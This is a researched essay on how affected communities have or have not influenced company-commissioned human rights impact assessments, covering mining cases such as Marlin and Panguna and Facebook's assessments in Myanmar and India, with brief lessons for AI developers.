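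The World Bank group had lent money for the mine, and its complaints office, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman, reviewed the consultation in 2005. *Dawn Paley rejoinder to Goldcorp's response to her article* quotes the office as calling the company's public disclosures "highly technical". Montana held many presentations in Mam and had the summary recorded in that language. According to the company, communities could hear the recording from October 2003, after the environmental approval. Interviewees told On Common Ground Consultants that people did not understand some of the material even after repeated presentations.

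Better explanations would not have been enough, because important facts were missing. When Montana submitted the study, nobody had established whether the ore would produce acid runoff or who used the water downstream of the waste dam, so even residents who understood the study could not have judged the risk to their water. The study emphasized benefits and left out predictable harms such as inflation and an influx of outside workers. It also had no baseline data for Sipacapa, although 13 per cent of the land for the original project came from there.

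### Nobody had to accept a refusal

In June 2005 the municipality of Sipacapa held its own vote, and people rejected mining almost unanimously, according to CNCA. Glamis tried to get an injunction against the vote and failed. But in 2007 the Constitutional Court ruled that the result was not legally binding. The mine carried on because the voters lacked the legal power to stop it, not because they were confused by the question or too shy to answer.

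One possible remedy is for the state to do the consulting. An International Labour Organization convention that Guatemala ratified in 1996 requires governments to consult Indigenous peoples before allowing anyone to explore for or extract resources on their lands. Guatemala had never set up a proper procedure for this. On Common Ground Consultants concluded that Montana could not meet the convention's requirements alone, because the duty belongs to the government.

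However, the convention requires only a good-faith effort to reach agreement and does not give Indigenous peoples a veto. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further in *Saramaka v. Suriname* (2007), holding that for large projects with a major impact on Saramaka territory, the state had to obtain the people's free, prior and informed consent as well as consult them.

The general principle of consultation has wide support, including from the World Bank, Oxfam and the United Nations, according to *Conflict transformation through prior consultation*, a study of Peru by Schilling‐Vacaflor and Flemmer (2015). But in *Unfulfilled promises of the consultation approach*, Flemmer and Schilling‐Vacaflor (2016) examined the first state-led consultations in Bolivia's and Peru's extractive industries and concluded that Indigenous participation had been less effective than the model promised.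 Changing who runs the meetings evidently does not solve the problem by itself. Governments often want the project too, because it brings them revenue, and they decide which communities count as affected. In mining and hydrocarbon conflicts in Bolivia, Colombia and Peru, officials have avoided consulting communities by denying that a project overlapped with the communities' land.

Prior consultation often changes nothing partly because people want different things from it. *Participation on the Edge*, which compares mining and hydrocarbon projects in Bolivia, Peru and Mexico, identifies three aims. Some environmentalists hope to keep destructive projects off Indigenous land. Some advocates of Indigenous rights want a way to negotiate money for communities, while governments and companies want less violence and a stable setting for the project. A consultation that ends in a payment and a peaceful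 start to drilling would meet the last two aims but not the first.

*Rethinking the consultation-conflict link*, a study of Bolivia's gas sector, finds that narrow consultations suppress conflict in the short term by limiting people's opportunities to mobilise against a project. A government that measures success by the absence of protest could therefore mistake this suppression for agreement. The study also finds that consultation can make conflict worse, because people use it to negotiate broader grievances. In the Andean countries, communities have sometimes had more success in blocking extraction when they refused the official consultation altogether, which makes the boycott at Marlin look less like a missed opportunity. This does not prove that refusal works, since communities strong enough to refuse may also be the ones most able to win.

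### People were afraid

Everyone who agreed to take part in the Marlin assessment asked for complete anonymity, and they had reason to. By the end of 2009, at least 15 residents and some members of local organisations had faced criminal charges or trial after confrontations with the company. Some interviewees said that local employees kept quiet for fear of losing their jobs. The consultants found reasonable evidence that Montana had retaliated in 2006 against workers who tried to form a union, dismissing some of them, and that employees still expected the same treatment.

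People feared each other as well as the company. The consultants heard that supporters of the mine pressured fellow workers not to raise concerns, and the ombudsman's review had reported intimidation by both opponents and security guards. Keeping names out of a report may not protect people in a small village, because their neighbours might already have seen who went to the meeting.

Fear also prevented people from correcting the study. The consultants checked some information with the individuals who had supplied it, but thought the atmosphere was too tense for a wider round of checks. Residents therefore could not tell the consultants before publication that they had misunderstood a complaint or ranked it too low.

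Money also discouraged protest, though less obviously. Montana made funding for social projects depend on protesters not shutting down the mine. A village that wanted a classroom therefore had a reason to keep quiet about its objections and to resent a neighbouring village that spoke out. The consultants considered this condition a failure to respect freedom of expression and peaceful assembly, and recommended ending it.

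### Nobody had to reply

Montana could show that it had talked to many people. It recorded 47 meetings related to the impact study in 26 communities between June and October 2003, and it later estimated that its activities had reached more than 15,000 people. The consultants found attendance figures but little about agendas, the issues people raised or Montana's responses, and no one can tell from such records whether a meeting changed anything.

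Goldcorp promised a public response to the 2010 assessment, which was more than many companies offered at the time. But it was responding to the consultants, and a woman who had described damage to her house had no right to learn what the company had decided about it or why. If she used Montana's complaint procedure, the company itself would investigate and rule on her complaint, with no outside review.

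Hiring outsiders to do the listening can make this worse. Oxfam America's *Community Voice in Human Rights Impact Assessments* points out that a company that relies entirely on outside experts may not learn much. Residents talk to a consultant, who then writes a report for managers who did not hear the conversations. Some company-led studies do not interview residents at all. According to Oxfam America, common faults include relying heavily on desk research and interviewing only government officials and non-governmental organisations.

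Consulting people without committing to answer them is probably the easiest failure of mine and oil consultations for an AI developer to repeat. People who comment on a model specification will not usually face soldiers or criminal charges, and even late comments can be useful. But unless the developer commits to answering, they can't know whether anyone considered what they said.

### What consultation can still achieve

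Consultation that doesn't change the main decision may still be useful. People can learn what is planned, prepare for it, and bargain over the terms. At Marlin, Montana met some groups of sellers to settle a starting price for their land, then paid a consistent rate above the market price. The consultants thought many sellers, possibly most, were better off as a result, although nobody had collected the data to confirm it. The company says it spent more than 130 million US dollars on infrastructure in the region over the life of the mine. That figure includes equipment for the mine's own waste, and the company does not say how much say residents had in the spending.

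A published assessment can also help people who had no part in it. CNCA uses Goldcorp's own study against the company, citing the study's call for a halt and its criticism of how Montana handled grievances. A company can dismiss a campaigner's report as biased more easily than a study it paid for and promised not to edit.

The defence is weaker where the benefits depend on promises that nobody can enforce. Many people sold land partly because they expected jobs, contracts or community projects, and the consultants found that Montana had not kept all of these commitments. The original price may also have been unfair to later sellers, because land values had risen. Independent advice and written agreements would have made consultation over land more valuable, even without a veto over the mine.

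Compensation also cannot settle a disagreement about whether the mine should exist. Montana offered Sipacapa a royalty that the law did not require, but the municipality had not accepted it when the consultants wrote their report.

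## When have affected communities changed the outcome?

At the Panguna copper mine in Bougainville, an autonomous region of Papua New Guinea, residents demanded an assessment, helped set its terms through their lawyers, and held most of the seats on the committee that oversaw it. In November 2026, six years after the residents' complaint, the mining company Rio Tinto promised $250 million towards a fund to address the damage.

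Bougainville Copper Limited (BCL), majority-owned by Rio Tinto, worked the Panguna mine from 1972 to 1989 and released close to a billion tonnes of waste into the Jaba and Kawerong rivers. An uprising over the pollution and the division of the profits shut the mine, and a civil war of about a decade followed. Nobody cleaned up the site. In 2016 Rio Tinto gave its shares to the governments of Bougainville and Papua New Guinea. More than 25,000 people live around the mine or downstream of it, according to RNZ's *Panguna mine legacy assessment reveals ongoing devastation* (2024).

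### The complaint about Panguna

The Human Rights Law Centre, an Australian legal organisation, described conditions around the mine in its 2020 report *After the Mine*. On 29 September that year, it filed a complaint against Rio Tinto with the Australian National Contact Point (AusNCP) on behalf of 156 residents, as OECD Watch records. The AusNCP is the counterpart of the Canadian office that received the complaint about Marlin. These offices can bring a company and its critics together but cannot order anyone to pay. The residents wanted Rio Tinto to fund an independent assessment, contribute to a fund for repairing the harm, and take part in formal reconciliation according to Bougainvillean custom.

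The next month, Rio Tinto said it was willing to talk (AusNCP, *Initial assessment*, 2023). In their *Joint Statement by Parties* (2021), Rio Tinto and the Human Rights Law Centre announced that the company would pay for most of the assessment and BCL would contribute. Both companies would pay only if the fieldwork could be done safely, there was a suitable way to handle the money, and the wider membership of a new oversight committee endorsed the method. The fund and the reconciliation would wait until the assessment was finished. This was a risk for the residents, since Rio Tinto could have paid for the study and then refused everything else.

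### Who controlled the study

The residents' lawyers and Rio Tinto drafted the assessment's scope together. The Autonomous Bougainville Government's *Panguna Mine Legacy Impact Committee holds first meeting* lists the committee's 16 members. Ten represented the complainants, the clans, landowner associations, a women's federation and a Catholic diocese's listening project. The Bougainville government had two seats, and the national government, BCL, Rio Tinto and the Human Rights Law Centre had one each. An independent facilitator chaired the meetings. At the first meeting, Rio Tinto's representative apologised that the company had not "come forward earlier to understand the impacts".

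The committee appointed the consultants, the environmental firm Tetra Tech Coffey. It also approved the selection of its own secretariat, as the Autonomous Bougainville Government's *Panguna Mine Legacy Impact Committee* reports. The money passed through a separate company with independent directors, according to AusNCP's *Update Statement* (2026). Although Rio Tinto paid most of the bill, it could not write the brief or choose the consultants alone, as clients usually can.

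The number of seats each group held does not show how the committee settled disagreements. Some members also had more than one role. Theonila Roka Matbob, the lead complainant, was also a minister in the Bougainville government.

The study also had a large gap, because it left out the 17 years of mining and most of what people suffered in the war. It covered only environmental damage since mining stopped in 1989 and the social and human rights effects directly connected to that damage. The Bisha assessment in Eritrea also left out the years with the gravest allegations, but nobody representing the alleged victims had helped set that limit. At Panguna, the residents' own lawyers helped set the limit, which let the scientists concentrate on dangers that people still faced. Tetra Tech Coffey's *Papua New Guinea* (2024) explains that the first phase covered the subjects of greatest local concern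 and risk, including river crossings, clean water, landslides and sacred sites.

In October 2024 the scientists presented their draft results to large gatherings in Bougainville and took comments before finishing the report, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Pressure building on Rio Tinto to address harms*. The consultants at Marlin had thought the atmosphere was too tense for a similar check.

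### What the scientists found

The report came out on 6 December 2024, after two years of soil, water and food sampling, household surveys and interviews. The Human Rights Law Centre's *Landmark investigation into former Rio Tinto Panguna mine confirms major environmental damage* quotes the main findings. Mine waste has changed the river system so much that it will not recover naturally for at least 100 years. Parts of the pit could collapse on the people who live and dig for gold there. Two sections of a levee could fail, one affecting about 50 households and the other about 30. People crossing the rivers risk sinking into quicksand, and floods cut villages off from clinics, schools and markets. Since 1989 the waste has spread over the Konaviru Wetland, where people used to hunt, fish and gather palm leaves for their houses.

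Some results were reassuring. The amount of copper seeping from the waste rock dump had fallen by about 90 per cent. Samples of community drinking water showed no health risk from mine-related chemicals or metals, except in water from the pit and the main river. The risk from eating locally grown food was low, though some of it needed more testing. Residents had feared for their water and gardens, so these results suggest that the scientists did not simply confirm the complaint. They left possible effects on people's health to a later phase.

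Published counts of the report's recommendations differ, but 24 is better supported than the higher figure. The Human Rights Law Centre counted 24 recommendations for addressing or reducing harm when the report came out, and Mining Technology attributes the same number to the report's own summary. A year later, *Rio Tinto urged to accelerate action on remediation of Panguna mine disaster* (Torre, 2025) gave the number as more than 30, which may also include proposals for further investigation.

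### From the findings to a fund

Rio Tinto said on the day of publication that it recognised the gravity of the impacts and accepted the findings, but it did not commit to paying for repairs. The month before, it had formed the Roundtable with BCL and the Bougainville government to work out a remedy. Residents' representatives held ten of the 16 seats on the body overseeing the study but had none at the Roundtable. In March 2025 Roka Matbob said that community leaders had been "shut out of the room". Rio Tinto (2026) replied to complaints about delay by saying that the Roundtable parties met community leaders regularly through the oversight committee. Residents had therefore gone from sharing in decisions about the study to being consulted about the remedy.

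The Bougainville government could speak for residents at the Roundtable, but it has other interests too. It regulates mining, and Bougainville owns 72.9 per cent of BCL, according to the Autonomous Bougainville Government's *Panguna EL01 Partnering Arrangements*. The government also wants to reopen the mine. In September 2026, after an attack on a camp at Panguna, President Ishmael Toroama said he would press ahead despite opposition from some groups, according to The Straits Times' *Attack hits Panguna camp as Bougainville backs copper mine restart* (2026). Residents do not all want the same thing. Small-scale miners still work in some of the unstable areas and could lose their income if those areas are made safe.

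The physical work was slow. Residents' leaders complained in December 2025 that some of the urgent dangers had been known since August 2022. BCL reported in March 2026 that it had demolished three unsafe walls identified through the assessment. It was still planning to remove hazardous chemicals from a port and deal with flooding at Kuneka Creek. Rio Tinto reports that a water project it supports had installed 56 rainwater systems and four boreholes by the end of June. The project is due to finish in 2028.

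On 16 November 2026 Rio Tinto announced that it would contribute $250 million over the coming years to a fund set up with the Bougainville government and BCL (Smith, 2026, *Rio Tinto to contribute $250 million to fund addressing Bougainville mine legacy*). The company says that community leaders agreed to the fund. The residents have obtained the assessment and a promise of money, but they had asked for an independently managed fund. Rio Tinto's public page on Panguna gives no details of who will manage this one, who can claim from it or when payments will start. The company also has not announced there that it will take part in formal reconciliation.

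The pledge comes to roughly $10,000 for each person living around or downstream of the mine. Whether that is enough depends on what it costs to stabilise levees and control flooding, and engineers are still studying both.

### Why did Rio Tinto agree?

The record fits the test for real influence well. Rio Tinto gave up its shares in 2016 and left the damage behind. Residents then asked for an assessment and a fund. The company agreed to the assessment, and the fund is meant to respond to the harms the assessment identified. Rio Tinto would probably not have paid for either if nobody had complained.

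But the Panguna complaint came when Rio Tinto had an unusually strong reason to show that it could treat Indigenous people better. In May 2020 the company had blown up ancient rock shelters at Juukan Gorge in Western Australia, against the wishes of their traditional owners. Less than three weeks before the complaint, it announced that its chief executive would leave over the scandal.

A lawsuit added to the pressure. In May 2024 another group brought a class action over the Panguna mine in Papua New Guinea, with money from a litigation funder. A judge dismissed it in September 2025 as an abuse of process, but an appeal was pending when the company made its pledge. The Bougainville government's hopes of reopening the mine may also have helped, since investors are likely to want the old liabilities settled first.

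AusNCP provided a place to talk but made no finding on whether Rio Tinto had breached the OECD guidelines, according to its *Update statement* (2024). Agreement was also easier to reach about a closed mine than about Marlin, where Goldcorp was earning money from the operation its opponents wanted to stop. Outside pressure probably explains much of Rio Tinto's willingness to pay. The assessment had more effect on what the money was for, because it identified particular walls, levees and creeks.

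### Studies that communities lead themselves

Residents at Panguna shared control of the study with the company. Under a method called Getting It Right, affected communities and their supporting organisations run the study themselves. Rights & Democracy, an organisation created by the Canadian parliament, began developing the method in 2004. As Oxfam America describes it, communities choose which rights to examine, interview the people involved, analyse the answers and send a report to the company and the government. The company doesn't control the questions, but the method gives nobody the power to make it act on the report.

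One of the first trials concerned a gold mine at Canatuan, on the Philippine island of Mindanao, run by an affiliate of the Canadian company TVI Pacific. The mine is on a mountain sacred to the Subanon people. Over ten months, a local team held eight focus groups with 97 community members. The team concluded that the mine had harmed several of the Subanon's rights, including self-determination and security. Rights & Democracy published the results in *Human Rights Impact Assessments for Foreign Investment Projects* (2007).

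Philippine law already required the consent of Indigenous peoples. A council of elders had given TVI that consent, but many Subanon denied that the council represented them. The assessment could document this dispute but not settle it. In 2007 Subanon leaders complained to the UN committee that monitors the treaty against racial discrimination. The committee raised the case with the Philippine government, but mining continued. In 2011 TVI acknowledged before a Subanon customary court that it had wronged the community, and took part in a ritual to cleanse the mountain. The court had its own authority among the Subanon and had been hearing the case separately, so the assessment deserves only part of the credit, if any.

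More tangible changes followed the method's use in Açailândia, in north-eastern Brazil. Families in the neighbourhood of Piquiá de Baixo lived beside pig-iron plants that covered their homes in soot. The mining company Vale sold iron ore to the plants and carried their products on its railway, but it did not own the plants. The International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH) and two Brazilian organisations used Getting It Right to study the effects, and published *How Much Are Human Rights Worth in the Brazilian Mining and Steel Industry?* in 2011. They documented breathing problems and other illnesses, and recommended that the authorities and companies resettle the families.

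Builders started work on a new neighbourhood for 312 families in 2018. The residents had chosen collective resettlement a decade earlier, before the assessment began, and they had to win land, planning approval and public housing money one at a time. Protests, prosecutors and years of negotiation all contributed. The assessment gave the residents evidence for their campaign and drew foreign attention to it.

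In both cases, the communities' reports were useful because people could take them to a body outside the company, such as a UN committee or a prosecutor's office. Neither case shows a company changing course because it read a community's report. Relying on outside bodies made progress slow, and people went on living beside the mine or the furnaces in the meantime.

### When an Indigenous nation is the assessor

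Before construction began, two First Nations in British Columbia, Canada, went beyond documenting harm and ran assessments that ended in their own decisions.

The Squamish Nation examined Woodfibre LNG, a plant for liquefying and exporting natural gas on the site of an old pulp mill in its territory. The companies behind the project paid for the review, but the Nation ran it and hired the experts. In 2015 the Nation set 25 conditions, some of them for the pipeline company and the provincial government. Woodfibre accepted the conditions that applied to it, and the Nation's council approved a legally binding agreement that October. One condition gave the Nation a say over how the plant would be cooled. The company had planned to use seawater, and people worried about the effects on herring and other marine life. The Nation chose air cooling, and the company redesigned the plant.

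This is strong evidence of influence, because the plan changed after a condition was set. It is also a good example of a company paying for an assessment without controlling it. The Nation still had to decide who spoke for its members, some of whom opposed the plant altogether. In 2018 its council approved the accompanying benefit agreements by eight votes to six.

In March 2017 the Stk'emlupsemc te Secwepemc Nation refused consent for Ajax, an open-pit copper and gold mine that the Polish company KGHM wanted to dig beside the city of Kamloops. The site included Pípsell, or Jacko Lake, which is central to the Nation's history and ceremonies. The Nation had held hearings in 2016 before a large panel that included elected leaders, elders, young people and representatives of its families. KGHM, community members and technical experts all presented their cases to the panel.

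British Columbia's ministers rejected the mine that December, and the federal government did the same in June 2018. Both governments had also carried out an environmental assessment, which found that the mine would seriously harm Indigenous heritage and the use of the land. Other things had also turned against the project. Kamloops city council had voted to oppose it, and the province had elected a new government in 2017. Copper prices rose that year, so a weak market does not explain the refusal well. The governments might have rejected Ajax anyway, but once the Nation had publicly argued that KGHM could not compensate for the harm to Pípsell, they would have found it harder to treat that harm as something the company could compensate for.

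Neither nation had a clear legal veto. Canadian governments have a constitutional duty to consult Indigenous peoples whose rights a project may affect, and courts can cancel an approval if the government consulted badly. In 2014 the Supreme Court of Canada had also recognised an Indigenous nation's title to land for the first time, over a large area of British Columbia. A company that built over a nation's objection risked years in court and perhaps the loss of its permits, so the nations' decisions mattered before anyone agreed that they were binding. The Subanon had a stronger consent law but much less chance of making a government enforce it.

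### Stopping a mine without an assessment

Some communities have changed far larger decisions without an HRIA. In Esquel, a town in the Argentine province of Chubut, Meridian Gold planned an open-pit mine that would use cyanide to extract gold. Residents marched and obtained a local vote. On 23 March 2003, 81 per cent of voters rejected the mine. The result was not binding, but within weeks the province banned open-pit metal mining and the use of cyanide in mining, and Meridian never built the mine. In December 2021, the province's legislature voted to allow large-scale mining in part of Chubut, but protests followed and it repealed the law within a week.

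Sipacapa's vote against Marlin was just as clear but did not change the outcome. One likely reason is that Marlin already had its licence and was about to start production. Another is that Guatemala's government supported the mine, whereas Chubut's politicians were willing to turn the vote there into law.

Opposition twice halted plans to expand the Yanacocha gold mine in northern Peru, which the US company Newmont controlled. In September 2004 thousands of people blocked the road to the mine for about two weeks to stop exploration on Cerro Quilish, a mountain that supplies water to the city of Cajamarca. The government withdrew the permit, and the company gave up its plans there. Protests began again in 2011 over Conga, a $4.8 billion expansion that would have replaced four mountain lakes with reservoirs. The government hired three foreign experts to review the environmental study, and they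 recommended saving two of the lakes and building bigger reservoirs. Opponents did not want the project even with these changes. Five people died in clashes in July 2012, and Newmont later shelved Conga.

Gold was close to its record price when protests first halted work on Conga, so low prices do not explain the stoppage. The sharp fall in the gold price in 2013 may help explain why Newmont never resumed work, because a company can more easily wait out a long blockade if it expects the price to keep rising.

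Blockades are effective because they cause expensive delays. *Conflict translates environmental and social risk into business costs* (Franks, Davis and colleagues, 2014) draws on interviews with people in the extractive industries and a study of 50 cases of serious conflict. It estimates that a mining project costing $3 billion to $5 billion to build loses about $20 million for each week of delayed production, mostly in postponed sales. Companies often overlooked such costs because they were spread across budgets and included managers' time. Half the cases involved a blockade, and in about a third of all cases the company suspended or abandoned the project.

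The estimate shows why a mining company should care about opposition, but it does not show that communities gain from opposing a mine. Franks and colleagues chose cases with serious conflicts, and more than a third of those cases involved deaths. The cost to the company also depends on when the conflict happens. A blockade of a mine about to open can cost millions of dollars a week, while one outside Panguna's abandoned pit in 2020 would have cost Rio Tinto almost nothing. To be heard, residents there needed both a complaint and the company's concern for its reputation.

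### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who paid for the study | Who governed it | When | Power to refuse | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panguna, Papua New Guinea | Mostly Rio Tinto | A committee with ten of 16 seats for residents' representatives | Three decades after mining stopped | Committee had to endorse the study's method; no veto over the remedy | Some safety works; a promised $250 million |
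| Canatuan, Philippines | Rights & Democracy | A local team | During mining | Consent required by law, but people disputed who had given it | A UN committee took up the case; mining continued |
| Açailândia, Brazil | Non-governmental organisations | The same organisations, with residents | While the plants were running | None | Evidence for a resettlement campaign that later succeeded |
| Woodfibre LNG, Canada | The companies | Squamish Nation | Before construction | No clear veto, but strong legal claims | Binding conditions and a new cooling system |
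| Ajax, Canada | Unclear | Stk'emlupsemc te Secwepemc Nation | Before construction | No clear veto, but strong legal claims | Two governments rejected the mine |
| Esquel, Argentina | No HRIA | No HRIA | Before construction | A non-binding vote | A provincial ban; no mine |
| Yanacocha, Peru | No HRIA | No HRIA | Before expansion | None in law; blockades in practice | Exploration on Quilish ended; Conga shelved |

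Who paid for an assessment was a poor guide to its result. Companies paid at Panguna and Woodfibre, where residents or an Indigenous nation got much of what they asked for. The study at Canatuan took no money from TVI and had little visible effect on the mine. Who could choose the experts and the questions mattered more, as did whether the people who ran the study had any power after it ended.

Timing limited what each community could win. The largest changes, at Ajax, Esquel and Yanacocha, came before the company had built what people objected to. By the time of the Panguna study, the most anyone could win was repair and compensation.

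In every case where a company or government gave way, it had something to lose by ignoring the affected community. Woodfibre might have faced a lawsuit over its permits, Newmont was losing production time, and Rio Tinto had a damaged reputation. This suggests that an assessment works mainly by directing pressure that already exists. People in Esquel stopped a mine without an HRIA, while a careful study failed to stop the one at Canatuan.

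A blockade can stop a mine, but it takes a technical assessment to find which section of a levee is likely to fail, or to show that most of the drinking water is safe. Protest alone would probably not have produced Woodfibre's cooling system, since the choice depended on technical evidence about two workable designs. Assessments seem to help most when people want a project changed or its damage repaired. They help less when people disagree over whether the project should exist, unless the assessors are themselves entitled to refuse it, as at Ajax.

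These seven well-known cases are not a random sample. The literature may never mention a village that asked for a road to be moved, whether it succeeded or got no reply. The two Canadian nations also had lawyers, recognised governments and courts that would hear them, which many communities near mines lack. It is also unclear from these cases whether the conditions that seem to have helped were missing where communities failed.

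## Have rights assessments of technology and AI repeated the mining record?

Technology companies have adopted the company-commissioned assessment from industries such as mining, along with some of its weaknesses. Facebook (now Meta) paid outsiders to study its effects on human rights in Myanmar and later in India. People in both countries had complained for years before the studies began, and unlike residents at Panguna, they did not share control of the studies.

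Facebook's assessors also had a harder task than assessors of mines, because people downstream of a mine can see the waste in their river, but Facebook users cannot see why they were shown one post and not another.

### Facebook in Myanmar

In 2009 less than 1 per cent of people in Myanmar had a smartphone or home internet. By 2018 about 20 million used Facebook, which came preinstalled on most phones sold there and was effectively the internet for most of these users. The company had no staff or offices in the country.

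In Myanmar, military officers, officials and some prominent monks used Facebook to spread invented stories about the Rohingya, a Muslim minority that successive governments had denied citizenship. In 2017 a military campaign of killing, rape and arson drove more than 650,000 Rohingya out of the country. The International Court of Justice ruled on 19 November 2026 that Myanmar had committed genocide, according to ABC News' *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026). The case was against the state, not Facebook, but Myanmar Internet Project's *Ahead of the ICJ Judgement* (2026), a statement from the day before the ruling, described the atrocities as a reminder of what can happen when digital platforms fail to stop organised hate.

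Local organisations had raised concerns with Facebook since 2012. Latonero and Agarwal (2021), in *Human Rights Impact Assessments for AI*, describe how the organisations' leaders travelled to the company's California headquarters several times between 2015 and 2017 and compared posts on the platform to the radio broadcasts that incited killings in Rwanda. Facebook listened to these warnings but did little in response.

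In 2018 Facebook commissioned Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a non-profit consultancy with corporate members, to assess its presence in Myanmar. BSR worked from May to September and published *Human Rights Impact Assessment: Facebook in Myanmar* (2018). Latonero and Agarwal write that Facebook commissioned the study after UN investigators had found genocide, but the investigators published their conclusions in August, three months after BSR started work. The study came too late for the people who had fled in 2017.

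The study was fairly open by the standards of mining. Facebook paid for it and commented on it before BSR finished, but BSR kept editorial control and Facebook released the whole report.

The consultation was thinner. BSR spoke to about 60 people outside the company, whom it counted together as "potentially affected rightsholders and stakeholders". They included government representatives, technology start-ups and foreign investors as well as activists and human rights defenders, so fewer than 60 were people whose rights Facebook had put at risk. Both of BSR's trips were to Myanmar, one of them to take part in dialogues that Facebook managed. Some of its interviewees, whose identities it kept secret for their safety, may have been Rohingya, but most of the Rohingya who had fled were in camps in Bangladesh. The Bisha consultants had likewise missed people in exile.

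BSR also concentrated on the future, as the Bisha consultants had. It said that it was not investigating past violations, and that judging how well Facebook's policies worked in practice was outside its scope. BSR considered benefits as well as harms such as incitement to violence. It examined how digital payments and an online marketplace might raise living standards, and it recommended bringing Facebook's programme for women in business to Myanmar.

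### Was Facebook responsible?

Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company can cause a harm, contribute to it, or be directly linked to it through its products or business relationships. A company that causes or contributes to a harm should stop doing so and help repair the harm. A company that is only linked to a harm has a much lighter duty, which is to use whatever influence it has over the people responsible.

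BSR concluded that Facebook was only linked to hate speech and incitement, because users had posted the material in breach of Facebook's rules. It did find that Facebook contributed to harm when it removed legitimate posts by mistake, so Latonero and Agarwal are wrong that BSR found no contribution to any harm. BSR's findings are odd, though, because they imply that Facebook was more responsible for deleting a harmless post than for circulating a call to violence.

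Latonero and Agarwal blame the finding partly on BSR's failure to examine the News Feed, which chooses the posts each user sees and their order. Facebook reportedly designed it to favour posts that people are likely to react to or share, and alarming falsehoods often attract many reactions and shares. Suppose a monk posts an invented story about a murder. "Linked" may be a fair description of Facebook's role if the feed shows the story to his followers in chronological order, but Facebook has helped to spread it if the feed puts it at the top of a million screens because it makes people angry.

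BSR knew that an algorithm ranked the feed, and it recommended research into how hate speech spread in Myanmar. But it reached its conclusion about responsibility before anyone had done that research.

More interviews by BSR could not have filled this gap. At Panguna, residents knew which river crossings were dangerous, and scientists could test the water themselves. A comparable study of Facebook would have needed records of which posts the feed had promoted and to whom, and only Facebook held them. Likewise, someone can describe a harmful answer from a chatbot but cannot find out how many other people got the same one.

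Latonero and Agarwal's other main complaint is that BSR said almost nothing about the history of the Rohingya's persecution. They argue that any assessment in Myanmar should have started with that history, since companies are supposed to deal with the most severe harms first. BSR referred readers to other organisations' reports for background. In its findings on discrimination, it wrote about ethnic minorities in general and did not name the Rohingya.

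Other reviewers were also disappointed. According to Lawfare, BSR somewhat played down Facebook's responsibility. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) called the report anodyne and suggested that newspapers had taken it for a confession partly because of Facebook's own announcement. That announcement, Warofka's *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (2018), said that the company had not done enough before 2018 to stop people using its platform to incite violence.

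### What changed in Myanmar

Much of what Facebook announced alongside the report had begun earlier. In August 2018, while BSR was still working on the report, the company banned 20 individuals and organisations, including the commander-in-chief of Myanmar's armed forces. It had already planned to have at least 100 people reviewing posts in Myanmar's languages by the end of the year, and Warofka reported in November that it had 99.

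Warofka also reported that Facebook had acted on about 64,000 pieces of hate speech in the third quarter of 2018. It had found 63 per cent of them before receiving a complaint, up from 13 per cent at the end of 2017. This is progress, but the percentage covers only the hate speech Facebook acted on, not what it missed.

Some later changes follow BSR's recommendations more closely. BSR had proposed a company-wide human rights policy, and Facebook issued one in 2021. Hakim pointed out in *Do Not Trust Facebook to Enforce Human Rights* that this was eight years after the company had learned how people were using its platform in Myanmar. BSR had also urged Facebook to help international investigators, and by August 2020 the company was giving a UN body data it had preserved in 2018.

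The strongest evidence that the people BSR consulted had influence comes from Myanmar's election of November 2020. Several of them had warned that the election would bring hate speech and manipulation, and one stressed that Facebook had two years' notice. BSR then recommended a plan to reduce the risks. According to Meta (2022), the company set up a round-the-clock operations centre for the election, brought fact-checkers to Myanmar, limited the forwarding of messages and broke up six networks of deceptive accounts.

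Even here, the assessment was only one source of pressure on Facebook. UN investigators had condemned the company's role, and politicians in Washington were asking about it. One interviewee told BSR that Facebook began to take real action only after an open letter from Myanmar's civil society groups attracted attention in April 2018. The letter probably did more than the years of private meetings before it. Mining companies have similarly responded to blockades and bad publicity after ignoring complaints.

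Taking part also required a good deal of work from local organisations. They had been finding and reporting dangerous posts for years, usually with few staff. One interviewee said, "At times it feels as if Facebook has outsourced the job to us."

### The India report that Meta kept

India is Facebook's largest market by number of users. In late 2019 the company commissioned the law firm Foley Hoag to assess the human rights risks there, according to Access Now. The firm interviewed more than 40 activists, journalists and other members of civil society.

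The most damaging allegation was about the company's own staff. Ankhi Das, Facebook's top executive in India, stepped down in October 2020. According to TIME, a Wall Street Journal investigation had found that she had stopped the platform from removing accounts of ruling-party members, some of whom had called for violence against Muslims.

Facebook's human rights impact assessment report on India took so long to appear that people began to suspect interference. JURIST's *Civil society questions Facebook for delaying India human rights impact assessment report* (2022) mentions fears that the company was narrowing the study by raising technical objections and asking for more data. More than 20 rights groups wrote to Meta, Facebook's parent company, calling for the report's release.

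In July 2022 Meta published four pages that it had written about the assessment. They listed the topics of Foley Hoag's recommendations, such as content moderation and product changes, but not the recommendations themselves. They also revealed that Foley Hoag had not assessed whether Meta's moderation was biased. Human Rights Watch's *Meta and Hate Speech in India* (2022) notes that Meta did not explain this omission and had no plans to publish anything more.

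The India assessment is a clearer case of capture than the Myanmar one, because Meta could withhold the report and did. It is less clear who kept the question of bias out of the study. Foley Hoag may have thought it lacked the evidence or access to answer that question. But the omission spared Meta a finding on the accusation that had led one of its senior executives to leave.

Meta (2022) gave safety as its reason in a reply to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. It cited the Guiding Principles, which say that disclosure should not endanger affected people or staff, and said it had consulted human rights and legal experts. The danger was real, because a hostile government can threaten local staff, and Meta had employees in India but none in Myanmar. That would justify removing names and incidents, but it does not explain why every recommendation had to stay secret, when BSR had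 published a full report on Myanmar without identifying anyone it interviewed.

People who had given evidence could not find out what had happened to it. Ritumbra Manuvie, a legal scholar whom Foley Hoag interviewed, told TIME that the firm had heard how Facebook helped fringe groups hunt down interfaith couples. The four pages Meta published did not mention this. At Marlin, residents could at least read the consultants' report and check whether it included their complaints.

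Meta says it has since changed its rules on posts that expose people at risk and increased its moderation workforce, which has reviewers for 20 Indian languages. Some of these changes may have come from the interviews, but nobody outside the company can tell, because the recommendations that would connect a complaint to a change are secret. ARTICLE 19's *Meta* concluded that setting up a human rights team had not meaningfully improved the company's dealings with civil society.

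In August 2022, three months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Meta replied that no other technology company had released findings from a rights assessment covering a whole country. There is no public register of rights assessments of generative AI, so it is hard to say how many developers have carried one out, let alone how many spoke to the people affected.

### Who decides what counts as an impact?

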